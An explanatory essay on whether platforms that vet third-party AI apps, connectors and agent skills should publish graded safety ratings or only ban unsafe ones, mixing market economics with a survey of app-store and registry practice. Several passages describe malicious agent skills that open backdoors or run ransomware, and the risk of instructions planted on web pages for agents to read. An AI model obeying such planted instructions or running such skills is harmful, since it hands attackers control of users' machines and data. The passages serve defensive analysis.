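# Should a platform that vets third-party AI applications publish its safety ratings or only remove the unsafe ones?

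## What a platform learns from vetting and what it can tell users

A third-party AI application is a chatbot, plugin, connector, agent skill or API that one company makes and another company, the platform, offers to its users. A connector links a chatbot to an outside service such as a mailbox. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that an AI agent follows to do a task. An API lets other software use a model. The platform may run an app store, a plugin directory or a marketplace for model APIs, and it decides which applications to list.

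Many platforms also vet applications, using staff or software to check them for safety before or after listing. The platform then gives each application a safety rating, its estimate of how likely the application is to cause harm. Users may never see that rating, and often they can tell only that the application is listed.

It is not obvious whether users should see more of what a platform learns from vetting. Light, Johari and Weintraub (2023), in *Quality Selection in Two-Sided Markets*, found conditions under which a platform earns most by removing the worst sellers and telling buyers nothing about the differences among the rest. They had ride-hailing and online shopping in mind, where a bad choice usually does less harm than a bad AI application can.

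A platform also has many applications to check. Developers released nearly 1.3 million new apps for iPhones and Google Play in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the same months of 2025, according to figures quoted in *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026). Not all of these are AI applications, but AI tools now write many of them, often with security flaws. Mawson cites researchers who found at least one security vulnerability in nine out of ten of the AI-generated open-source applications they studied, more than 9,000 in all.

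### What can go wrong

Leaked data is the most ordinary harm. Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper" app that passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early 2026, a security researcher accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users through an exposed database, as Malwarebytes reported in *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Some of the messages were about suicide.

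Malicious code is rarer and worse. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent skill named math-calculator that is presented as a tool for arithmetic. One line of its script connects to the attacker's server, which lets the attacker control the user's computer. Skills of this kind run with all the permissions of the person who installs them, so nothing further blocks the attack.

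An application can also harm people just by what it tells them. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten therapy and companion bots to endorse six bad ideas, among them dropping out of school and dating a 24-year-old teacher. Clark counted 19 endorsements out of a possible 60 (the per-bot figures in the study add up to 20). The differences among the bots matter more than the total, with six endorsing one idea each and a companion bot named Nomi endorsing five.

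Other applications work as the user wishes but harm someone else. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, tested apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. The group's *Broken Promises* listed 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress the woman in the picture or put her in a bikini. Harm to people who never chose to use an app is called third-party harm, and publishing ratings affects it differently from other kinds of harm.

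### Why the platform knows more than the user

Economists call it asymmetric information when one side of a deal knows something about the product that the other side does not. The work Liu and colleagues did to find the malicious skills shows how large this gap can be. They collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and used pattern-matching software and a language model to scan them for suspicious code or instructions. The scan flagged 4,287. They ran each of those in a sealed-off environment baited with fake passwords and keys, and 762 set off an alarm. Two of the researchers then reviewed these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

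By subtraction, the checks divide the skills into four groups: 94,093 with nothing suspicious in them, 3,525 that looked suspicious but did nothing alarming in the test, 605 that set off an alarm but did not turn out to be malicious, and 157 that were malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. A platform that ran the same checks and only removed the malicious skills would list the 605 alongside the 94,093, with nothing to tell users which were which.

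Users judging an application's safety for themselves would probably look at its ratings and download count, but attackers can inflate both. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign against ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills and inflated their download counts and ratings so that they appeared above legitimate alternatives. Publishing a skill there required one file and an account more than a week old.

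Experience with an app does not help users judge its safety much either. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the economics of credence goods, a class that Michael Darby and Edi Karni described in 1973. The standard example is a car repair. The car runs again, but the customer cannot tell whether it needed the new part or only a small adjustment. In the strict sense, the seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Economists also use the term more loosely for anything whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using it, and the safety of an AI application often fits that looser sense. A calculator can return correct sums while someone copies the user's passwords. *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (OECD, 2026) reports that the security firm CovertLabs found that 196 of 198 mostly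 AI-powered iPhone apps had leaked user data, which users could not have seen on the screen. Experience may even mislead users, as with Clark's bots. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without talking to another human, and praised her for it, so she might well have given them five stars.

A platform knows more about an app than users do, but users know little, and the platform can still miss unsafe apps. The undressing apps had passed review at Apple or Google, whose own rules forbid them. Both companies removed dozens after the January report, but in later tests for the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, 18 of 46 Apple apps and 20 of 49 Google Play apps could undress women.

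### Ban, pool or disclose

Safety comes in degrees. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found 109 that could make deepfake nudes. They rated another 16 "partially safe" because those apps refused some attempts but not others. Agent skills have a similar middle ground. A skill written without malicious intent can still be risky if it has far more authority over the user's machine than its task requires. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) bases its whole method on this distinction between intent and risk.

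Suppose a platform sorts applications into four safety grades, from 1 (riskiest) to 4 (safest). It can ban a grade, which means refusing or removing the applications in it. It can pool grades, which means listing their applications under one label so that users cannot tell them apart. It can also disclose grades, which means showing users the grade each listed application received. A platform can combine these actions. The information structure is the full rule that determines which applications are banned and which of the rest users can tell apart.

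| Policy | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" |
| Ban the lower two, disclose the rest | off the list | off the list | "3" | "4" |
| Ban the lower two, pool the rest | off the list | off the list | "listed" | "listed" |
| Ban nothing, pool in pairs | "basic" | "basic" | "trusted" | "trusted" |
| Ban nothing, pool everything | "listed" | "listed" | "listed" | "listed" |

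The picture comes from Light and colleagues, who divide a quality scale from 0 to 1 into four equal ranges, or grades, A₁ to A₄. They write the policy in the second row as {A₃, A₄}, which keeps the two grades separate, so buyers know whether a seller's quality is between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 0.75 and 1. The policy in the third row, {A₃ ∪ A₄}, merges them, so buyers know only that quality is at least 0.5. The platform bans any grade missing from the braces. It may merge or drop grades, but it cannot split them more finely than its own checks allow or assign labels at random. Even with these limits, four grades allow 51 different policies that don't ban every grade.

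Every row of the table except the first is coarse disclosure, meaning that users end up with fewer categories than the platform has. The second and fourth rows both leave users with two labels, but the ban in the second row removes applications, while the pairs in the fourth keep them and hide some of the differences between grades. Suppose someone wants a grade 2 application to make birthday cards on an old laptop with nothing worth stealing. Under the ban, that person can't get it. Under the pairs, they can, but they can't tell it from a grade 1 and may install the one with the backdoor. A cautious user who would gladly pay extra for grade 4 fares well in the second row and badly in the third and fourth.

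The comparison changes again when an app harms someone other than its user. Banning the app protects the woman in the photograph, at least from apps in that store, but publishing a bad rating does not, because the user wants the app that was rated badly and the rating might help him find it.

### What buyers make of a pool

A user who faces a pool has to guess. In the model of Light and colleagues, buyers know the platform's policy and expect the average quality of what is under the label, with each seller weighted by how much it sells. For a pool of grades 3 and 4, with qualities q₃ and q₄ and sales s₃ and s₄, that is

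expected quality = (q₃s₃ + q₄s₄) / (s₃ + s₄).

If both grades are at the middle of their ranges, 0.625 and 0.875, and sell equally well, buyers expect 0.75. If grade 3, the lower one, makes three quarters of the sales, they expect about 0.69, and a careful developer with few customers suffers because a careless one is popular. The model's results also hold for buyers who dislike risk and mark down a pool for it, which matters when one application in the pool could empty a bank account. The assumption that buyers know the mix is more doubtful than the use of an average, because someone who installs a calculator has very little idea what share of calculators are dangerous.

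If buyers pay for the average, the makers of the best products receive less than those products are worth, and some of them may leave. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad used cars, describes this problem. In its example, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But if the price is 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, and buyers still value the average car at less than the price, so no cars are sold at any price. With AI applications, the good product is the one whose maker paid for security testing, and under a single label a maker who skipped it can charge the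 same. A ban limits the decline, since a pool of grades 3 and 4 can fall no lower than grade 3. The analogy is loose in that Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, while a developer who has left a database open to the internet may well not.

### How the platform earns its money

The policy a platform prefers depends on what it is paid for. The best-known arrangement is a commission on price, such as the up to 30 percent that Apple and Google take from purchases inside apps. The undressing apps in the January report had brought in $117 million over their lifetimes, according to an analytics firm, so a 30 percent commission would be about $35 million. When the rate is fixed, the platform's income rises and falls with the total value of transactions, which is why Light and colleagues call that total "revenue". Such a platform benefits from high prices as well as many buyers,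 since one sale at $20 pays it as much as ten at $2.

Other income grows with use. A marketplace for model APIs may charge for each request, and an app store can sell advertising. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that both companies have run ads for undressing apps. In the January tests, a search for "nudify" in Apple's store brought up an ad for one of them above the ordinary results. A platform that earns money from use loses some whenever a warning puts someone off, even if the application is free.

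A platform can also charge developers for certification, either for the review or for the right to display a badge showing the application's published category. The badge's value to a developer depends on what users will conclude from it, and therefore on which other applications have it. The developer of a grade 3 application might pay well for a badge that grade 4 applications also carry, but nothing for one that shows it is grade 3.

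## What AI platforms publish about safety today

### Pass or fail

The largest app stores tell users very little about what their checks find. In 2025, Apple's reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million App Store submissions and rejected over 2 million, about 22 percent, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). More than 1.2 million of the rejections were new apps and nearly 800,000 were updates. Apple cited over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and rejected over 371,000 that copied other apps, were spam or otherwise misled users. Developers can fix and resubmit rejected apps, so one app may account for several rejections.

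None of this appears on an app's page. Apple's *Maintaining a safe App Store experience* lists what users can look at when choosing an app: other users' ratings and reviews, and a privacy label in which the developer summarises the data the app may collect. An app that passed at the first attempt looks the same as one that Apple rejected three times for mishandling data before approving it. The reviews are a poor substitute for Apple's own findings. Of the 1.3 billion ratings and reviews Apple processed in 2025, it blocked close to 195 million as fraudulent.

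Besides accepting or rejecting apps, Apple kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of search results and another 11,500 off its charts in the same year. If any of them stayed in the store, a user who followed a direct link to one would not have seen what Apple had found. Apps can also become unsafe after approval. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed into tools for financial fraud.

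The App Store's closest equivalent to a published safety tier is its Kids category, which has stricter rules on things such as advertising. Apple rejected more than 5,000 apps from the category in 2025. Parents can therefore tell that an app listed there was held to stricter rules, but adults choosing between chatbots have no comparable guide.

*Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) explains to developers the checks Google Play has added for apps that generate content. Google tests these apps when developers submit them and repeatedly afterward, because AI features are less predictable than ordinary ones. The tests check whether an app can make sexual images of people without their consent, as the undressing apps did. Aquino, who works on trust and safety at Google, asks developers to give reviewers an account with access to every AI feature, including the paid ones,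 and to keep records of the hostile prompts they tried, with proof that the model behind the app refuses them. An app that Google removes for this kind of content can no longer earn money or advertise on any of Google's platforms. Google will also act against an app that advertises undressing but can't do it.

So Google may hold both its own test results and the developer's for a single photo app. Aquino mentions no rating for users. If Google approved one app that refused every test prompt and another that refused nearly all of them, their listings would look alike. Both stores also lose their commission when they remove an app that people were paying for.

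### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's directory to outside developers in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The directory now lists plugins, which can combine connections to services such as Slack with skills for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set a minimum standard for all plugins. Developers must verify their identity, publish a privacy policy and, if a plugin needs a login, supply a working demo account. OpenAI scans skills automatically. It refuses plugins that collect passwords, card details or protected health information and, for now, any meant only for adults.

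OpenAI's stated policy is to refuse plugins that transfer money or cryptocurrency or trade investments. But *Plugins in ChatGPT*, its help page for users, advises people whose trades through the Coinbase plugin are still pending. At least one plugin therefore seems to have an exemption, and a user comparing two finance plugins could not easily tell which has one.

OpenAI collects more safety information than it displays. Developers must answer three yes-or-no questions about each tool in a plugin that connects to outside software: whether it only reads information, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet or other open-ended destinations. ChatGPT's safeguards use the answers. The help page tells users to review a plugin's description, skills, apps and setup requirements before installing it, but not these answers.

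The business model for ChatGPT plugins differs from that of the app stores. Plugins may sell only physical goods, may not carry advertising, and should normally send buyers to the developer's own website to pay. OpenAI is also testing a checkout inside ChatGPT with a few marketplaces. Its guidelines mention no listing fee or commission. OpenAI presumably gains from plugins mainly because they make a ChatGPT subscription more useful, so it is closer to a platform that earns from use than to one that earns from app prices.

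### Registries that publish scan results

Registries of agent skills publish the most about safety. One of them is ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. Attackers had flooded it with malicious skills, and it now shows a security audit for each skill and plugin.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes two scales. The audit status is advice on what to do, and runs from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious", with two more labels for audits that are unfinished or failed to run. The risk level is low, medium or high, and mainly reflects how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might have the status "Review" and a medium risk level even though nothing suggests bad intent.

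This comes close to the distinction between intent and risk in *Beyond Maliciousness*, but the two scales aren't fully separate. A high risk level can mean that a skill has a lot of authority or that it shows signs of malice. A skill gets a "Pass" only if the audit finds no visible issue above low risk, so an honest skill that needs access to a mailbox may get the same "Review" label as one whose purpose is doubtful. To tell them apart, a user has to read the findings, each with an explanation, the relevant part of the skill and a recommendation.

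The status draws on several scanners, whose results users can also see. One is VirusTotal, which compares the verdicts of dozens of security vendors, so a page might show that 2 of 64 vendors flagged a skill as malicious. Another comes from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw currently rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files because Tencent's scanner can't inspect them, even without a finding that the skill is dangerous. ClawHub hides findings in which it has low confidence and keeps the results of one type of scan for internal use.

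A rating between pass and fail lets a platform warn users about an app without removing it. In March 2026, ClawHub's page *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) rated the skill of that name "suspicious" with high confidence. The skill was supposed to check other skills for safety, and its documentation advertised VirusTotal scanning and asked for an API key. But its code only ran simple checks on the user's machine and exempted itself from them. The page explained the mismatch and suggested asking the skill's author about it. When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it said that suspicious skills would stay available with a warning and that it would block downloads of malicious ones. A store with only pass and fail ratings would have had to remove this skill or list it without comment.

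Vercel, a web-hosting company, is even more reluctant to ban skills from its registry, skills.sh. Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills, which numbered more than 60,000 when Vercel published *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Each skill's page shows the audit results, and developers who install a skill from the command line see them before installing. Vercel hides malicious skills from its search results and leaderboard, but anyone with a direct link can still reach the page, where a warning appears before installation.

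Vercel even publishes bad results for its own partners. In March 2026 Snyk gave a "Fail" and a high risk level to a skill made by Socket, one of the other two auditors. According to skills.sh's *socket-inspect* (2026), the skill failed because it makes an agent read public web pages, where someone could plant instructions for the agent. A week later a skill from Vercel's own labs got the same verdict because its example commands included access tokens, according to skills.sh's *vercel* (2026). One of the tokens was "gho_test_token_admin", which looks very much like a placeholder. Here too the explanation matters more than the label, because a user who reads only "Fail" can't tell a skill like this from one with a much more serious fault.

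Neither OpenClaw nor Vercel mentions a charge for listing or installing a skill. Tenable, a cybersecurity company, runs the CyberAgents Exchange, a registry of open-source agents, skills and connectors for security teams. IT Brief New Zealand reported that it has no fees for listing or using tools. In September 2026 Tenable (2026) announced an inspector for the exchange that uses OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Tenable matches the model to the risk of each submission to avoid spending heavily on harmless ones, so it has some estimate of risk before the main review begins. Beblow (2026), in *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector*, promises teams "a clear signal" about which tools are safe to bring in, which sounds closer to a yes or no than to ClawHub's pages of findings.

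### Badges for a closer look

OpenAI gives an "OpenAI Verified" badge to ChatGPT plugins from selected developers after reviewing the plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness. A user could easily mistake the badge for a safety rating, but OpenAI warns companies that it does not replace their own privacy and security reviews. A plugin without the badge may be just as safe, since its developer may not be in the badge program.

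Anthropic's connector labels take security into account. According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, Anthropic has reviewed "Verified" connectors for quality and security, and they have a checkmark by their names. "Community" connectors have passed only automated checks, and Claude reminds the user of this before connecting. "Custom" connectors are ones the user added without any review by Anthropic.

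These labels tell users how closely Anthropic has reviewed a connector, not how safe it found the connector to be. A new connector normally starts as "Community". If it seems highly useful to Claude's users, Anthropic may then pick it for a slower review in which people test each of its tools. All connectors have to meet the same criteria, whatever their label. If two companies make equally secure connectors, one for a popular calendar and one for a database that only botanists use, the calendar connector may get the checkmark while the database connector may never be considered for it. The database connector's developer can't get the closer review just by improving its security, because Anthropic decides automatically which connectors to escalate.

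"Verified" means that Anthropic has examined a connector more thoroughly, not that the connector would earn a grade of 3 or 4 in the four-grade example. "Community" may contain anything from grade 4 down to whatever the automated checks miss. A connector that passes a closer review is probably safer on average than one that never had it, but the lack of a checkmark is weak evidence of danger.

Anthropic also keeps some risks out of its directories by refusing entire categories of software. Its directory policy excludes software that transfers money, carries advertising or contains hidden instructions. It also excludes most software that uses AI to generate images, video or audio, with an exception for design tools that produce things like charts and logos. Google has to test each photo app to see whether it will digitally undress people. Anthropic avoids most of that testing by excluding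 image generators, but this keeps out harmless ones too.

### Who gets the malware scan

*Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check*, published by the technology site Novaknown in November 2026, argues that Anthropic withholds a safety check from small companies. According to the article, Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which starts at 20 seats. Its cheaper Team plan offers the same add-on marketplace to teams as small as two. A company of ten would have to pay for 20 seats to get the malware check.

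According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Enterprise plans include an automatic scan of third-party skills and plugins that members upload. The scan costs nothing extra and is not available on other plans. But Anthropic also runs a security scan on every version of every plugin in its public directory before that version goes live, which protects anyone who adds a plugin from there, whatever plan they are on. A small company without an Enterprise plan does not get a scan of files from anywhere else.

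That gap is still serious. Novaknown cites researchers at Cato Networks who altered Anthropic's own skill for making GIFs so that it downloaded and ran ransomware. An employee could easily get a doctored copy from a website or a colleague. Novaknown also notes that Microsoft scans every extension in the marketplace for its VS Code editor, free for all users, and uninstalls the bad ones from people's machines.

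The Enterprise scan has three possible results. If it finds nothing of concern, the skill installs with no message. If it can't fully verify the skill, the user has to acknowledge a caution banner before continuing. If it detects malicious content, it blocks the skill and shows a banner explaining why. In some organisations, an owner can override a warning or a block by choosing "Allow anyway", which removes the banner for everyone with access to that version.

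An employee who sees no banner therefore can't tell whether the scan cleared the skill, an owner overruled the scan, or no scan took place. Anthropic doesn't scan skills that were in the organisation before it turned scanning on. Administrators can look up the result for each item, but ordinary members can't. Different review outcomes also look the same to users of the public directory, though on a smaller scale. A plugin's developer can see whether a version passed at once or Anthropic held it for a human reviewer, and for some failures learns the type of problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. Users see only the published version.

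When a platform sells safety checks, the safety information customers get depends on which plan they buy. Anthropic warns an Enterprise customer about an uploaded skill but doesn't warn a Team customer with the same file. In the model of Light and colleagues, by contrast, all buyers see the same labels.

### What a ban can do

A ban is more effective on some platforms than on others. Apple tightly controls what runs on an iPhone, so most people who want an app it has refused will have to do without it. In about a month of spring 2026, Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside the App Store and approved alternative stores.

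Anthropic's refusal to list a connector has much less effect. Anyone who has the connector's web address can add it as a custom connector, and Anthropic confirms that it will work the same way as a listed one. The developer loses the label and the chance for strangers to find the connector. Even after a connector is reviewed and listed, its developer can change its tools at any time. On the CyberAgents Exchange, the code stays in its authors' own GitHub repositories, so removing a listing does not remove the code.

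Light and colleagues assume that a banned seller leaves the market. That fits the App Store fairly well but fits a directory of connectors badly, because a refused connector may still be available elsewhere. A warning may do some good there that a ban can't, because a user who looks for a connector that Anthropic refused will find no explanation of what was wrong with it.

### The platforms compared

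The table gives each platform's policy as of early December 2026, except that Apple's figures are for 2025 and Google's rules date from August 2026. Anthropic has two rows because its Enterprise scan covers files that its public directory does not handle.

| Platform | What it checks | What it refuses | What users see about safety | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | All apps and updates, for privacy, security and quality | Over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions | Privacy label, user reviews, Kids category | Commission on sales; advertising |
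| Google Play | Generative AI apps, repeatedly, for sexual images made without consent | Apps that break its rules, which also lose advertising and income | No rating from these tests | Commission on sales; advertising |
| ChatGPT plugin directory | Developer's identity, privacy policy and tools; automatic scan of skills | Adult content, collection of passwords or health data, most financial transfers | No safety rating; "OpenAI Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness | No commission stated; ChatGPT subscriptions |
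| Claude directories | Security scan of each plugin version; automated checks of connectors, with closer review of some | Money transfers, most AI image generators, advertising, hidden instructions | "Verified" or "Community", by depth of review | No commission stated; Claude subscriptions |
| Claude Enterprise scan | Third-party skills and plugins that members upload | Malicious files, unless an owner allows them | Banner for a warning or a block, nothing for a pass | Part of the Enterprise plan |
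| ClawHub | Skills and plugins, with several scanners | Malicious skills; skills with compiled Python files | Audit status, risk level and most findings | No charge stated |
| skills.sh | Skills, through three outside auditors | Hides malicious skills from search and leaderboard | Audit results and risk levels | No charge stated |

The biggest platforms usually pool applications. Apart from the Kids category, Apple, Google and OpenAI give all the applications they accept the same safety label. Anthropic's directory labels connectors by depth of review and pools those with the same label. Only ClawHub and skills.sh publish a graded safety finding for each application, and ClawHub leaves some findings out. The App Store has more than 850 million visitors a week, so most people who install AI applications probably only ever see pooled ones.

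A platform pools apps only if it knows of a difference between them that it doesn't show. Apple may not rank the apps it approves, and a reviewer who only checks whether an app breaks a rule doesn't produce a ranking. Still, the apps missing from Apple's charts, the test records that Google requests and the answers that OpenAI collects about each tool suggest that these companies could tell users more than they do.

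How the platforms earn their money does not fully explain the difference. Apple and Google take a commission and pool, while the two registries that publish grades mention no charge, but OpenAI also pools and its guidelines mention no commission. The registries also differ from the app stores in other ways. Many of their users are programmers who can understand a finding about access tokens, and ClawHub began publishing its scans when it badly needed to regain trust.

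## When the platform takes a share of the price: why banning can earn more than grading

An app store that takes a fixed share of every payment earns more when users pay more. If it published its safety grades, cautious users would pay extra for the safest applications. But Light and colleagues found in a 2024 paper in *Operations Research* that such a platform can often earn more by removing the lower-graded applications. Whether it does depends mainly on how many buyers would pay for the better grade if the cheaper one disappeared.

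### From a policy to a menu

In the model, each buyer takes one product or none. A buyer of type m who pays a price p for a product of quality q gains mq − p, so m is the most the buyer would pay, in dollars, for each unit of quality. Someone with m = 2 would pay up to $4 for a product of quality 2. For AI applications, quality would be the safety rating, and m might be high for a law firm and low for someone making birthday cards. The platform can't see any buyer's type, but it knows F(m), the share of buyers whose type is below m.

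Each information structure leads to a menu, which lists a price and an average quality for each label that buyers see. The platform sets only the bans and labels, and the prices and qualities result from how sellers and buyers respond. It chooses the bans and labels that lead to the menu with the highest revenue. Revenue is each price times the number of buyers who pay it, added up across the menu.

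A monopolist that sells several versions of its own product, such as first-class and second-class tickets, faces a similar problem. In the standard analysis, published by Mussa and Rosen in 1978, the monopolist earns the most by selling different qualities to different buyers. Light and colleagues reach a different answer for platforms, which don't pay for the quality of what they list and can't freely choose the menu of options.

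### Six hundred buyers and two grades

Suppose applications come in two grades. Lower-rated applications have quality 1 and cost their developers $1.50 per sale, while higher-rated applications have quality 2 and cost $4. Competition between developers drives prices down to cost. There are 600 potential buyers, whose types m are spread evenly from 0 to 3, so each 50-cent band of m contains 100 people.

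If the platform bans the lower grade, the 200 people with m above 2 pay $4 each, and revenue is $800. If the platform lists and labels both grades, people with m between 1.5 and 2.5 buy the lower grade. People with m above 2.5 buy the higher grade, because the second unit of quality is worth the extra $2.50 to them. The 200 people in the first group pay $1.50 each and the 100 in the second pay $4 each, so revenue is $700.

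If the platform pools the two grades, buyers take the cheapest application and the price falls to $1.50. The higher-rated developers would lose $2.50 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers foresee this and expect a quality of 1, and 300 of them pay $1.50 each, for a total of $450.

The ban earns the platform $100 more than disclosure. Of the 200 people who would have bought the lower-grade application under disclosure, the 100 with m between 2 and 2.5 buy the higher-grade one instead. They pay $2.50 more each, although they would have preferred the cheaper application, and the platform gains $250. The other 100, with m between 1.5 and 2, buy nothing, so the platform loses $1.50 on each of them, or $150 in total.

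The result changes if few people care much about quality. Suppose m follows an exponential distribution with rate 2, so the number of people above any given m falls by 63 percent with every extra 50 cents. Of the 600 people, about 30 now have m above 1.5, 11 have m above 2, and 4 have m above 2.5. Banning the lower grade moves 7 people to the higher grade and drives 19 away. The platform gains about $17 from the first group and loses about $28 from the second. Its revenue is now about $44 with the ban, $55 with both grades on display and $45 with the pool.

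| Policy | Revenue per potential buyer, m uniform from 0 to 3 | Revenue per potential buyer, m exponential with rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the lower grade | $1.33 | $0.073 |
| List both and disclose | $1.17 | $0.092 |
| List both and pool | $0.75 | $0.075 |

Light and colleagues use the same numbers in an illustration, but the prices and qualities are swapped in print. With the numbers as printed, nobody would buy the lower grade. The cutoffs they discuss, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, fit only the assignment used here.

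### How quickly the number of keen buyers falls

In the example, the ban pays if at least three people move up for every five who leave. The general rule depends on the density f(m), which measures how many buyers there are around each value of m. Its elasticity is the percentage by which the density changes when m rises by 1 percent:

elasticity = m f′(m) / f(m).

Banning the lower grade earns at least as much as keeping it if the elasticity is −2 or higher among everyone who would buy that grade, and keeping it earns at least as much if the elasticity is −2 or lower among all of them. The two policies tie at exactly −2, where the density is proportional to 1/m² and three people move up to the higher grade for every five who leave. An even spread of types has an elasticity of 0, which favors banning. The exponential distribution in the example has an elasticity of −2m, which runs from −3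 to −5 among buyers of the lower grade and so favors keeping it.

Light and colleagues express the same condition by requiring the function F(m)m to be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. The function's second derivative is 2f(m) + m f′(m), which is zero or more exactly when the elasticity is at least −2.

The paper lists several families of distributions that can satisfy the condition, including power laws and some beta and Pareto distributions, but the condition is more demanding than this list may suggest. If m has no upper limit and its density never falls faster than 1/m², the average of m is infinite. No real population would pay an infinite amount on average, so the condition can hold for everyone only if m has a ceiling, as it does in the uniform example. A market in which most people care a little about safety, some care more and a very few care enormously would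 probably violate the condition among the people who care most.

But when competition holds prices at cost, a platform deciding whether to drop its lowest grade needs to know the elasticity only for the types who now buy that grade. These are the types with m between p₁/q₁ and (p₂ − p₁)/(q₂ − q₁), where p₁ and q₁ are the price and quality of the lowest grade, and p₂ and q₂ are those of the next grade up. For many distributions the elasticity falls steadily as m rises, so if it is still above −2 at the upper end of this range, the platform can ban the grade without checking the rest of the range.

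Light and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate the elasticity by experimenting with prices. That would be harder for safety than for quality in general. Raising a chatbot's price would show how many fewer people buy it, but it wouldn't separate what people would pay for humor or speed from what they would pay to keep their messages private.

### Why one category can beat any number

The main theorem extends the comparison to any number of grades. If F(m)m is convex over the whole range of types and the feasible menus meet two further conditions, which Light and colleagues together call regularity, then some menu with a single price-quality pair earns at least as much as any other. Under such a menu, the platform bans some sellers and gives all the others the same label.

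One way to follow the proof is to treat the menu as a series of steps. In the uniform example, moving from nothing to the lower grade costs a buyer $1.50 for one unit of quality, and moving from there to the higher grade costs another $2.50 for one more unit. If every buyer took both steps, the platform would have revenue of $4 per person. It has less because some buyers stop at the lower grade or buy nothing. When a step costs m dollars per unit of quality, a share F(m) of buyers don't take it, so the platform misses out on F(m)m dollars per person for each unit.

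Banning the lower grade turns the two steps into one that costs $4 for two units, or $2 per unit, which is the average of $1.50 and $2.50. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. In the example F(m) = m/3, so F(m)m is 1.33 at m = 2, while its values at m = 1.5 and m = 2.5 are 0.75 and 2.08, which average 1.42. For two units, the platform therefore misses out on $2.67 with one step and $2.83 with two. Subtracting these from $4 gives the $1.33 and $1.17 in the table.

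The same argument works for n grades. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the price and quality of grade i, with p₀ = q₀ = 0, and let mᵢ = (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)/(qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁) be the cost per unit of the step up to it. Revenue per potential buyer is

pₙ − Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) F(mᵢ).

If the platform lists only the top grade at the same price, its revenue is pₙ − pₙF(pₙ/qₙ). The average of the mᵢ, weighted by the quality each step adds, is always pₙ/qₙ. So if F(m)m is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the top grade alone earns at least as much as the full set of grades. If F(m)m is concave, the inequality reverses and the full set earns at least as much as the top grade alone.

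This comparison holds the price of the top grade fixed. But once the platform removes the lower grades, some of their buyers want the top grade, and demand for it may exceed supply at the old price. The two regularity conditions deal with this problem.

Banning can earn the platform more than grading if two conditions hold. First, the platform can always replace a menu of price-quality pairs with a single pair whose price and quality are at least as high as those of the menu's top pair. This is true if banning everyone except the best sellers doesn't lower those sellers' prices or quality. Second, the highest price that any one-category policy leads to must be no higher than the monopoly price, which is the price that would bring in the most revenue for that quality if the platform could set it directly. A ban may then push the price up toward the monopoly price but not past it, so revenue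 rises with the price.

In the uniform example, the monopoly price for the higher grade is $3, so its actual price of $4 exceeds the limit. Banning the lower grade still earns the platform the most. Competition keeps the higher grade's price at $4 whether or not the lower grade is listed, so the platform can list the higher grade alone at the old price. The proof then needs only Jensen's inequality.

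### Who sets the prices

Light and colleagues apply the theorem to two kinds of market. On a ride-hailing or cleaning platform, the platform sets one price for each label and the sellers decide how much to work. These prices must balance supply and demand for every label, and at most one set of prices does so for any given set of bans and labels.

Suppose such a platform has 1,000 potential buyers, with m spread evenly from 0 to 1, and sellers in grades 3 and 4 of the earlier four-grade scale, with qualities of 0.625 and 0.875. The sellers in each grade together offer 20 units of work for every cent of the price. If the platform shows buyers both grades, the price is about 26 cents for grade 4 and 14 cents for grade 3, and revenue is $168. If it bans grade 3, the price of grade 4 rises to 32 cents. Sales drop from 784 to 636 units, but revenue rises to $202. If it pools the two grades, the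 price is 19 cents and revenue is $141.

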